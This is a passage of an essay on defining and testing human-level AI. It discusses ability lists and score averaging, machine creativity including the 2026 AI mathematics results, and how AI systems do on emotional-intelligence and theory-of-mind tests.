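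Google DeepMind's position on testing creativity has changed. Morris and colleagues suggested in *Levels of AGI* that tests should include creativity, but the new framework, which three of them also worked on, leaves it out. Burnell and colleagues explain that researchers still disagree about how to define and measure creativity. A common definition requires creative work to be both new and of high quality, but quality is subjective, depends on the field, and is especially hard to judge in something entirely new. Novelty and quality may also be features of intelligent behaviour in general, in which case there would be no separate faculty to test. Burnell and colleagues add that testers can still measure some ingredients of creativity, such as flexible thinking, knowledge of the world and problem solving.

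Creativity is hard to measure, but so is social cognition. Whether someone behaved appropriately at a funeral, for example, is also a matter of judgement and depends on local custom. Creativity may not be separate from the rest of intelligence, but social cognition isn't either, and Burnell and colleagues included it as a composite. They could have done the same with creativity.

They might reply that some questions about social cognition have right answers, such as whether the shopper knows about the mould, while nobody can write an answer key for poems. That seems a good reason to leave creativity out of the tests for now, but it doesn't show that a machine without creativity could match people.

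Testing the abilities that make up creativity may not be enough to measure it. In explaining why they left creativity out, Burnell and colleagues say that cognitive flexibility includes generating a wide variety of ideas. But the framework's entry for cognitive flexibility mentions only switching between tasks, concepts or ways of thinking, so tests based on that entry would miss idea generation, the part most relevant to creativity. The framework covers scientific creativity better, because problem solving includes coming up with new hypotheses, experiments and solutions, but it has nothing similar for fiction or music.

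### Measuring a machine against people

Burnell and colleagues propose a three-stage protocol. Testers first give the machine a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should target particular abilities and vary in format and difficulty. The questions should stay private so the machine can't have learned the answers in training, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results.

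In the second stage, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should be representative of adults who have finished secondary school. This is probably a lower standard than the one in *A Definition of AGI*, where a full score represents a "highly proficient" educated person who has mastered everything on the test.

For each faculty, the testers then calculate the share of people the machine outperforms. If 1,000 people took part and the machine beat 800 of them at memory but only 300 at social cognition, it would be at the 80th percentile for memory and the 30th for social cognition. A machine above the median in all ten faculties would probably do well in many real-world tasks, but one below the median in even one faculty would probably struggle with some.

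Most people would not meet the standard of being above the median in all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 (2 to the power of 10) would meet it. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the true share is higher. For example, if scores followed a normal distribution and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, about one person in 11 would be above the median in all ten.

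Researchers also disagree about whether a system's tools should count toward its abilities. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose what their systems contain and the parts may be hard to separate. They admit that this is a bit like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. *A Definition of AGI* switches off web search for its memory tests and treats reliance on search as a way of covering up a poor memory. The same disagreement would arise in scoring a person and a machine working together.

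The Google DeepMind paper shows profiles only for imaginary machines because several of the faculties did not yet have good tests. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, the blog post that announced the framework, Burnell and Kelly (2026) offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties with the biggest testing gaps, including social cognition. So in March 2026, Google DeepMind's researchers thought that social cognition was probably necessary for AGI and that existing tests did not measure it well.

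### Turning ten scores into one

Of the three lists, only the one in *A Definition of AGI* came with scores for real systems. The table gives each domain's score as a percentage of the marks available.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 100 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | 20 | 40 |
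| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40 | 40 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 40 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | 30 | 30 |
| **Average** | **27** | **57** |

These scores are now out of date. In August 2026 the project's website, also called *A Definition of AGI*, still gave the results for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and later models don't seem to have published scores on the ten domains. Those models are clearly stronger overall. On a capability index from the research group Epoch AI, GPT-4 scores 126, Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) 153 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) 162. The index doesn't use the ten domains, so it can't show which of them have improved.

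The reasoning score is probably out of date. GPT-5 got no marks for adaptation, the ability to work out a hidden rule from feedback and notice when the rule changes. *A Definition of AGI* relates this to ARC-AGI-3, where the best models now score close to 100 per cent.

*A Definition of AGI* gives every domain the same weight in its average. Skill at solving unfamiliar problems strongly predicts other mental abilities in people, but the paper gives it no extra weight because the same pattern may not hold in machines. The paper also recommends publishing the whole profile of scores, because the average can mislead. A machine that averages 90 per cent but scores zero for memory storage, for example, would have a kind of amnesia.

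In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) objects to the average itself, because it lets strength in one ability make up for the complete absence of another. A geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, doesn't allow this. A single zero makes it zero, so GPT-5's geometric mean is 0, however good it is at mathematics.

Both are special cases of a more general formula:

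$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $n$ is the number of domains, $s_i$ is the score in domain $i$, and $p$ controls how much high scores can make up for low ones. With $p = 1$ the formula gives the ordinary average. As $p$ approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, and $p = -1$ gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. As $p$ falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati averages $M_p$ over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1. This gives GPT-5 a score of 24 per cent and GPT-4 a score of 7 per cent.

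Fourati started from a slightly different total for GPT-5, 58 per cent, and replaced every zero with a tiny positive number. Because of that replacement, the paper reports a geometric mean of 16 for GPT-5 when the exact answer is 0. The size of the tiny number is arbitrary, and making it a thousand times smaller would cut the 16 to about 8. The combined measure is less sensitive to this choice, and comes to about 22 with a true zero and the scores in the table.

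Fourati also points out that versions of GPT-5 scored between 10 and 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of the grid puzzles, and that these scores are much closer to 24 per cent than to 58. This is weak support, because the percentages measure different things and need not match.

A better argument for penalising gaps is that some abilities are bottlenecks. A nurse doesn't need a sense of rhythm, but can't do the job without remembering yesterday's shift. An ordinary average suits abilities like rhythm (a small part of the auditory domain), and a geometric mean suits abilities like memory. But the geometric mean is too sensitive near zero. If GPT-5 had scored 1 rather than 0 for memory storage, it would still have remembered almost nothing, but its geometric mean would have risen from 0 to about 39. Its ordinary average would have risen from 57 to 57.1.

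Suppose someone adds emotional ability as an eleventh domain with the same weight as the others. GPT-5's ten scores add up to 570, so a score of 0 on the new domain would lower its average to 570/11, or 51.8 per cent, and a score of 100 would raise it to 670/11, or 60.9 per cent. Disagreement about GPT-5's emotional ability could therefore change its average by at most about nine points.

Adding emotion as a domain would matter much more for a machine that was close to being an AGI. A machine that scored 100 in all ten original domains and 0 for emotion would have an average of 90.9 per cent and a geometric mean of 0. It would be an AGI by the original list but not by the longer one.

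### Who decides what goes on the list?

*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that no definition of AGI can be neutral about values. It calls intelligence a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Health is another, because to call someone healthy is to describe their body and to judge that it is in a good state. Likewise, anyone who lists the abilities that make up intelligence has to decide which kinds of behaviour are worth having. Leaving out physical skills, for instance, treats the mind as more important than the body.

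Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' paper is older than two of the three lists, but it discusses Adams and colleagues directly. Adams and colleagues present their framework as a practical starting point that lets researchers compare results. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reply that this approach still assumes human-level AI is worth pursuing, which people with other values might dispute. That is true of the research programme, but it isn't much of an objection to the list, because people who fear AGI also need a way to tell how close it is.

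One reply to *Levels of AGI* is that the best standard for measuring progress may not be the best one for assessing risk. The same applies to ability lists. A regulator worried about manipulation would want separate scores for persuasion and deception, which the Google DeepMind framework groups under a single faculty. A hospital would care more about whether the machine can tell that a patient is frightened.

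Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also treat the demand for measurable abilities as a value choice. Once people agree on a common measure, they tend to take it for granted and organise their work around it. This could happen with Google DeepMind's framework. The company's researchers left creativity out mainly because it is hard to measure, and the prize money went to tests of abilities on the list. Their reason was sensible, but developers who use the framework as a guide will have less incentive to work on creativity.

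Most AI tests also examine one system working alone. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think that tests in social settings would push research in a different direction. The setting matters a great deal for testing social skill, because a machine can answer the question about the mouldy crisps by itself but needs somebody to negotiate with to show that it is good at negotiating.

The history of intelligence testing also gives reason for caution. Critics have long argued that standard tests are unfair to disabled people and to some ethnic groups, and a psychologist complained in 1923 that intelligence is just what the tests test. His complaint partly applies to *A Definition of AGI*, because its domains come from a theory based on existing tests and could easily omit an ability that test designers neglected. The paper concedes that its list isn't exhaustive, that its examples are specific to English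 and not culturally neutral, and that other weights could be reasonable.

Defenders of the lists can accept most of this. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves don't regard value choices as a flaw. They want people to make these choices openly, with more input from those whom AI is likely to harm. A measure can also be useful even if values affect what it measures. For example, doctors have good reason to take a patient's blood pressure even though health is a thick concept.

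Publishing the full profile also helps, because readers can then weight the abilities by their own values. A hospital could give social cognition five times the weight and ignore mathematics beyond what is needed to calculate drug doses. Readers can't do this for abilities missing from the list, such as creativity, because those have no scores.

Defenders of the list can use evidence to decide whether to add a missing ability. Burnell and colleagues call their list a starting point and say that researchers still need to find out how each faculty relates to real-world performance. If a test of creativity predicted how well machines do at research or design, even after taking the ten existing scores into account, that would be a factual reason to add creativity. The same goes for a test of empathy that predicted how well machines care for patients. People would still have to decide which kinds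 of work matter, but that is easier to argue about than what intelligence really is.

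## Creativity as a condition of human-level AI

Testing machines for creativity requires a definition of it, and the best-known one comes from the philosopher Margaret Boden. In *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), an essay for the National Humanities Center, she counts an idea or work as creative if it is new, surprising and valuable. A random string of letters isn't creative, even if it is new, because it has no value. A nurse who follows the ward manual does something valuable that isn't new. She would be creative if she got a frightened child to wear an oxygen mask by pretending they were both astronauts, an approach she had never seen anyone use.

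Boden calls an idea psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if nobody has ever had it before. The astronaut game is only psychologically creative, because other nurses have surely thought of it too. Most people have psychologically creative ideas fairly often, but few ever have a historically creative idea that anyone else cares about. A definition that compares machines with the median adult can therefore require psychological creativity at most.

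Psychological creativity is hard to establish in a language model because an idea it produces may have been in its training text. Historical creativity is easier to check, because the model can't have copied an idea that nobody had before.

Boden also distinguishes three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as when a cartoonist draws a government as a leaking boat. Exploratory creativity finds new things within an existing style or set of rules, such as a new blues song. Transformational creativity changes the rules, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. For example, nineteenth-century mathematicians dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and discovered new kinds of geometry.

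In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), Boden argues that creativity is part of ordinary human intelligence and that AI can model all three kinds of creativity she identifies, though AI researchers may never build a new Shakespeare. She sometimes puts machine "creativity" in quotation marks to mean that the computer at least appears creative. The difference between being creative and appearing creative matters for human-like AI, but a definition based on performance only requires the machine to produce the work.

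### Can a machine originate anything?

Ada Lovelace raised the classic objection to machine creativity in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. In the same notes, she suggested that it might compose elaborate music, so she didn't think its output had to be dull.

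Turing replied to Ada Lovelace's objection that machines can't originate anything in the 1950 paper that introduced the imitation game. He thought the objection was false if it meant that machines never surprise anyone, because they often surprised him. In response to the claim that machines never do anything really new, he asked how people can be certain that their own original work didn't just grow from what they were taught.

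The point about teaching is the stronger of these replies. Surprise is weak evidence of creativity, because badly written programs often surprise their authors too. But Lovelace assumed that programmers know how to order a machine to do whatever it does, and this isn't true of language models. Their developers set up a training process and then have to find out what the model can do.

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001) turned the objection into a test in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*. A machine passes if it produces something by a process it can repeat, rather than by a hardware fault, and its designer cannot explain how it did so, even using everything they know about the machine's architecture, stored knowledge and basic functions.

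This test is weak because it measures the designer's ignorance instead of the quality of the work. A language model could pass with a bad poem, because nobody can trace through billions of numbers why it produced one rhyme rather than another. If a general account of how such models predict text counts as an explanation, no language model can pass, however good its poems are. A model that passed this year would also fail next year, without having changed, if researchers learned to read its inner workings. Vannacci's demand for behaviour that the mechanism can't explain has the same problem.

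Mark Riedl's *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (2014) drops the condition about explanation. A human judge asks for a kind of work with specific constraints, such as a story with a talking cat, and checks whether the result meets them. The judge can then make the constraints harder. This test is more useful, but the judge still decides what the machine should make.

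### Words, poems and stories

Psychologists often test creativity by measuring divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different ideas. In *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (2026), Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues compared language models with 100,000 people on a test of listing ten nouns as different from one another as possible. A program scores each list by how far apart the words are in meaning, so "cat, dog, hamster" gets a low score. GPT-4 scored higher than the average person, but the more creative half of the people scored higher on average than any of the models, and the top tenth scored higher still.

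GPT-4 is now an old model, so the gap at the top may have closed. A bigger problem is that the test rewards distance between words without measuring value. Combinational creativity requires finding a worthwhile link between distant ideas, and a list of unrelated words has no links. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues also found that GPT-4 scored higher when they turned up a setting that makes its word choice more random. This fits the guess in the Dartmouth proposal that imagination involves some randomness, but it also suggests that a model can do better on the test without having better ideas.

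People who judge finished work blind take its value into account. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, showed 1,634 people a mixture of poems by a famous poet and imitations by an early version of ChatGPT. Participants identified the source correctly 46.6 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In a second experiment, readers rated the AI poems higher than the human ones on most qualities, but gave lower ratings when they believed a poem came from an AI.

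Most of these readers were not experts on poetry. Porter and Machery think they preferred the AI poems partly because they found them easier to understand, and a poem can be easy to understand without being very good. The effect of the label also shows that judges who know the source are partly judging the source, so studies that aren't blind will underestimate machines.

Experts are harder to please. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked trained writers and AI models to write short passages in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. When the models were given only instructions and examples, expert readers strongly preferred the human versions. After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI versions, by a wide margin for style and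 a smaller one for quality.

This is good evidence of exploratory creativity, at least for short passages. It is much weaker evidence of transformational creativity, since the authors had already invented the styles. It also doesn't show that a model can keep a novel interesting for 300 pages.

Another problem is that models tend to produce similar work. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most answers were versions of two ideas, time as a river and time as a weaver. A person asked 50 times would probably repeat himself too, so repetition by a single model isn't very damning. The agreement between models is more worrying, because 25 novelists would surely not have agreed so much.

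People who use AI can also produce work that is more alike. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, let some writers get story ideas from a model. Readers judged their stories to be more creative than those of writers without this help, but the stories were also more similar to each other. Whether this counts against a machine depends on the comparison, because a model with one good style may match one good writer but can't replace a whole literature.

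### The mathematical results of 2026

Mathematics is a better test of historical creativity than fiction. If mathematicians have failed to find a proof for fifty years, a correct one is new and they already want it. A program called Lean can check every step, so they don't need to rely on taste to decide whether the proof is correct.

djbinder (2026) writes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AI systems have become superhuman at finding solutions to open problems. Of the 100 open problems mathematicians discussed most, 32 were solved in the six months to early December 2026, more than were solved from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

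The largest release came from OpenAI on 6 October and contained 722 papers on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63 per cent of these problems and solved special cases of another 27 per cent. OpenAI had tried the model on about 4,000 problems that specialists had failed to solve, so it fully solved roughly 6 per cent of them. OpenAI's own statement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, says that each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that a single AI agent produced almost all of the results from a single prompt.

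Most of the AI results needed a general argument, since only 78 of the 372, or 21 per cent, are counterexamples. Computers are good at searching for counterexamples, and one is enough to refute a general claim, but this doesn't explain most of the results. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

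Many of the results show combinational creativity. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number could grow only very slightly faster than *n*. In May 2026 an OpenAI model refuted this with tools from algebraic number theory, a very different branch of mathematics. Aaronson (2026) adds in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* that a human mathematician, Will Sawin, soon improved the model's construction.

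Roman Sauer describes a more personal case in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). His favourite trick replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a distant field. OpenAI's model used the trick, along with two papers that developed it, to solve two problems that Sauer thought were about as unrelated as they could be. He calls the solutions "deeply creative" and says he was stunned. Although the trick was his, the model showed combinational creativity by finding where else it would work.

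The most famous result in the October release is about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The model proved that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians could previously rule out zeros in only a thin sliver of that region. Leech and colleagues rate the result's significance as unprecedented but its originality as low, because the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. This seems a little harsh. The value of a combination doesn't depend on how unusual its parts are, and nobody had managed to make these two methods work together, though both were available to every specialist.

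A proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the zeros in question lie on a single line, came in November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with Claude models. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search. He started with an easier version of the problem, then moved to one in which he hoped to combine two ideas. He says Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. This is combinational creativity again, but it is weaker evidence of what a machine can do unaided, since Alpöge supplied much of the direction.

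Transformational creativity is harder to find. A good candidate is the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is about as hard as finding an exact answer. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for much of her career, said that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" and compared it to something made by aliens. She also complained that the paper was almost impossible to read without help from an AI. Aaronson (2026), who is married to Moshkovitz, published her comments along with his own in *The Mathocalypse*.

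Another candidate is Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether a general method can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had been stuck because nobody could describe the whole numbers inside the system of fractions in the particular way they wanted. OpenAI's model reached the answer without describing the whole numbers at all. It dropped an assumption that everyone else had worked under, much as the nineteenth-century geometers did.

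Whether this is transformational in Boden's sense depends on which rules one has in mind. The proof changed the rules for attacking Hilbert's problem but not the rules of mathematics, and it didn't create a new subject as non-Euclidean geometry did. The same is true of the strange code. AI now seems capable of small transformations of this kind, but there is little evidence that it can make large ones.

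It may also be thin because people were looking at the wrong sort of achievement. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), the mathematician David Bessis says that his second-best theorem is "shockingly easy to prove" once the preliminaries are right. The hard part was finding the right concepts. Open problems are stated in concepts that people already have, so even solving every problem on a list might not show this kind of creativity.

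Surprise, the remaining criterion in Boden's definition, is easy to find in the release. One paper settled a question in quantum computing that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg had posed in 2007, and the answer was the opposite of what most experts expected. The method, rather than the result, surprised Moshkovitz, who had always believed that the Unique Games Conjecture was true.

Together, these results make it very hard to argue that machines have no creative competence. A machine has produced work that no one had produced before and that experts found surprising and valuable. Few people ever produce such work.

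### Choosing what is worth making

A machine that solves a problem has not originated the problem, to use Lovelace's word. Most of the evidence so far concerns whether machines can produce valuable work, which is a different ability from choosing which work is worth producing.

People chose the questions behind most of these results. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave its model the 4,000 problems. With some irony, Anderson (2026) describes the usual method in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* as finding a problem that a respected mathematician liked enough to write down, pasting it into a model with a few words of encouragement, and waiting an hour or two. Up to early August 2026, AI's greatest successes in mathematics had been answers to questions that Erdős posed, according to Quanta Magazine's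 *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026).

Hardly anyone asked the models to choose problems, so this doesn't show that they are bad at it. Nicholas Williams, another contributor to the Proofs and Prompts collection, points out that mathematicians also have to think about what the good conjectures should be. A model that answers a question from a list doesn't do that work.

In a few cases, people have let a model help choose which problem to work on. The programmer Dan Abramov asked Claude to pick an open problem about surreal numbers, a number system that the mathematician John Conway introduced. A month later he had a Lean proof of a conjecture Conway had made about 50 years earlier. In *How I Vibed a Proof of Conway's Conjecture*, Abramov (2026) says he wanted a result that pulled him in, not just any result. Abramov had chosen the field and Conway had posed the problem,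 so Claude's part in the choice was fairly small.

In *Claude-shaped science* (2026), the physicist Matthew Schwartz describes letting Claude look for problems that suited its abilities. This led him to build a toolkit for exact calculations, and Claude found that similar calculations come up in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. The connections were often correct but scientifically unremarkable. They became more interesting after Schwartz brought in experts, who steered the work towards questions that people in those fields cared about.

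This is probably the most direct evidence here on a model's ability to choose what to work on, and it is unfavorable, though it is one physicist's account of one project. A capable physicist working alone in ecology for the first time would probably make similar mistakes, so it might be fairer to compare Claude with a newcomer than with the experts who corrected it. Models can already choose experiments well within a research task that people have set, but deciding which task deserves the effort is a broader kind of choice.

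Some mathematicians think people will keep this choice however good the models get. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, accepts that AI may help to propose and evaluate questions, but argues that a machine cannot decide what matters to us. He calls this a categorical point rather than a prediction about what AI will be able to do. He compares a proof to gold. If somebody learned to make gold cheaply, nobody would accuse appraisers of cheating for lowering its price the same day.

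Braverman is right that people decide what they value, just as readers decide what they enjoy. But an editor can be very good at predicting what readers will enjoy, and a machine could have or lack the same skill. The definition of HLMI excludes advantages that come simply from being human, so Braverman's point would not count against a machine under that definition. Schwartz's point would, because making unremarkable suggestions is a failure of skill.

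In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) assumes, without trying to prove it, that AI will soon be superhuman at most or all aspects of mathematics. If "all" is right, that includes choosing questions. A year earlier, the same claim about solving questions would have sounded far-fetched.

Others think the comparison misses the point. Baez (2026) quotes the mathematician Marcolli, who regards mathematics as partly a form of self-expression, like the arts. Marcolli advises mathematicians to stop asking which famous problems to work on and look for the mathematics "that lives only inside you". On this view, AI's ability to solve problems is essentially irrelevant. This may be good advice for a mathematician, but self-expression can't be a condition of human-level AI if the definition is based on performance, because two identical proofs would count differently depending on whether the maker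 had anything to express.

Definitions of human-level AI differ in how much a machine must decide for itself. Illustrators, session musicians and many programmers mostly work to someone else's brief, so a machine could do a great deal of paid creative work without choosing a subject. That might satisfy the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires only "most" economically valuable work. HLMI covers every task, including deciding what a novelist's next book is about and which research projects to drop.

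Researchers could test this ability more directly than they have so far by asking a model and a group of mathematicians to propose new questions in the same field. Other specialists, without knowing who proposed which, would then choose the questions they would like to spend a year on.

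## Social and emotional competence as a condition

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, the psychologist Mark Davis says of empathy, "Everybody comes up with a definition, but nobody agrees." Davis and his co-authors warn of the "jingle fallacy", the assumption that two things are the same because they share a name. The same problem affects socio-emotional competence, the ability to read, reason about and respond well to the feelings, beliefs and expectations of others. It has at least six parts, and a nurse might need all of them with a patient who says he's fine the night before an operation.

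| Part | What the nurse does |
|---|---|
| Recognising emotion | Notices that his voice is shaking |
| Theory of mind | Works out that he expects to be awake during the operation |
| Cognitive empathy | Understands that he is frightened, and embarrassed about it |
| Felt empathy | Feels some of his fear, or is sorry that he has to go through it |
| Managing emotion | Keeps her own tiredness out of her voice and calms him down |
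| Acting well over time | Comes back at four as she promised, and remembers in the morning what scared him |

A person can have some of these without the others. Even felt empathy is two things, since a surgeon can be concerned for a patient without sharing the patient's fear.

AI researchers sometimes use "emotional intelligence" in a different sense. Cichocki and Kuleshov (2020), in *Future Trends for Human-AI Collaboration*, define an AI with emotional intelligence as one that can assess and regulate itself, for example by judging how much noisy data has affected its performance. They explicitly distinguish this from recognising people's emotions. A weather program that estimates its own errors would meet part of this definition, even though it couldn't comfort the patient.

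### Testing emotional intelligence

The psychologists John Mayer and Peter Salovey treat emotional intelligence as an ability, like reasoning, rather than a personality trait. Their model has four branches, which don't include felt empathy: perceiving emotions, using them to help with thinking, understanding them, and managing them.

The best-known test based on the model is the Mayer–Salovey–Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT). *What Is the Ability Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) Good for?* describes some of its tasks, in which test-takers identify emotions in faces and abstract pictures, judge which moods help with which kinds of thinking, and work out how feelings blend or change.

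The test's designers had to decide what counts as a right answer. They first proposed scoring by general consensus, so that an answer earned more points if more people gave it. Critics objected that this could fail to identify people who understand emotions unusually well. *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2* explains that the designers then recommended a consensus of experts. A test-taker who chooses the same answer as 81 per cent of the experts gets 0.81 points. Some other tests base their right answers on a psychological theory of what causes each emotion.

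Consensus scoring probably favours language models, because they learn to predict what people would write. A model could get a high score just by knowing what people usually say about feelings. But much of human emotional skill may consist of the same knowledge.

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five other tests, all multiple choice, to six models, including ChatGPT-4 and DeepSeek V3. In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker must choose whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. In another, a colleague who has just lost his job starts crying ten minutes before the test-taker has a meeting. Each model took each test ten times. The table compares the models' average scores with those of the people in the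 original validation studies.

| What the test covers | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best action in an upsetting situation | 78% | 52% |
| Working out what someone feels, or why | 78% | 60% |
| Identifying mixtures of emotions | 85% | 67% |
| Regulating one's own emotions at work | 86% | 56% |
| Managing other people's emotions at work | 75% | 45% |
| **Average** | **81%** | **56%** |

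Most of the people were students, so the models outperformed ordinary young adults, not trained counsellors. The students don't seem to have been unusually bad at the tests, though, since 467 other people averaged 62 per cent on the same tests, or short versions of them, in a later part of the research.

Exposure to the questions in training probably doesn't explain the result. The models could have seen some of them, since the full lists for three of the tests are online. But the questions about regulating one's own emotions are under copyright and harder to find, and the models led by 30 points on them, as large a lead as on any of the tests.

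That test has a different problem. It describes a situation that would irritate or worry most people and asks what the test-taker would think. Someone who admits he would spend the evening resenting his boss loses points, even if he knows he shouldn't. A model can choose the healthy thoughts without having any irritation to control. Its score of 86 per cent shows that it knows how people should handle their feelings, which is useful for giving advice, but not that it could handle feelings of its own.

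ChatGPT-4 was also good at writing new tests. People found its versions about as hard as the originals overall, and those who did well on an original tended to do well on the new version (a correlation of 0.46). The quality was uneven, and one test was so easy that people scored 93 per cent, compared with 69 on the original. Still, inventing a situation and several plausible wrong answers takes more understanding than picking an answer from a list.

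Schlegel and colleagues point out that these questions are clear and self-contained, unlike real emotional situations, which are often ambiguous or incomplete. The questions were also all in writing, so the results don't show whether a machine would notice a shaking voice.

### Who knows what

Psychologists often test theory of mind with a false-belief task. A character puts an object somewhere and leaves, someone else moves it, and the test-taker has to say where the first character will look. Children usually learn to answer correctly between about ages four and six.

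Early language models could pass the standard version of a false-belief test and fail a slightly different one. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a story in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes that it contains chocolate. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman changed the story so that the bag was transparent, and GPT-3.5 often answered as if the person could not see the popcorn.

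*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) introduces 14 new test items based on Ullman's changes, because newer models might have seen the originals in training. The paper tests GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini, which reason at length before answering, and Claude with its reasoning switched on and off. The models were nearly perfect on the standard tests, including ones about what one character thinks another believes, and on stories about lies, jokes and misunderstandings.

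On ten of the 14 altered items, Claude got full marks with reasoning and 70 per cent without it. On the other four, every model scored zero except GPT-5, which got half marks on two. In one of the four, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Claude answered that Adu would look on the chest, since he didn't know Lin had moved it. But the flower is in plain view, so Adu should see it when he walks in.

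De Haan and colleagues think the models failed because the change is obvious only to someone who pictures the room. Claude also called the story "a classic false belief task" in its reasoning, so it may have recognised the type of puzzle and given the usual answer. Either way, the mistake is more about what Adu can see than about how beliefs work, and a person reading quickly might make it too.

Other research also suggests that many errors have little to do with understanding minds. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the best models still do worse than people on longer and harder tests, but that their scores rose substantially when a separate program interpreted the story and kept track of events. This suggests that the models understand belief better than their scores indicate, but a machine nurse that lost track of who had told the family about a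 diagnosis would still do harm.

How a model solves these tasks matters for judging whether it is human-like. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) found components of the model Qwen2.5 that track whether a representation differs from the current state of the world. The same components are active when the story is about an out-of-date photograph instead of an out-of-date belief. So the model relies at least partly on a general mechanism, although it may also have one specifically for beliefs. For human-level AI, this matters only if the general mechanism fails where people differ from photographs, such as when someone pretends to be fine.

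A bigger limitation is that a model may correctly answer questions about people's minds without using that knowledge when it interacts with them. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) calls answering such questions literal theory of mind and using the knowledge in interactions functional theory of mind. It reports experiments in which doing well at the first did not guarantee doing well at the second.

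### The same reply with a different label

People often react differently to an AI's reply when they know that an AI wrote it. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 participants. In one of them, participants described a recent emotional experience and received a reply written by an AI. The researchers told some participants that an AI was writing the reply and others that another participant was. Those who believed that a person had written their reply rated it as more empathic.

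The difference was 0.34 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a normal distribution, a random participant from the "human" group would give a higher rating than one from the "AI" group about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the label had no effect. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the experiment with a different model and 272 participants and found a slightly larger difference of 0.47.

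The label mostly affects judgements about feeling. In Zhao's data, participants rated replies labelled "AI" clearly lower for sharing their feelings and for caring, but the gap for understanding them was small enough to be due to chance. Rubin and colleagues likewise found that the effect came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feelings and care. This makes sense, because a reader can believe that a machine understands a bereavement without believing that it feels sad.

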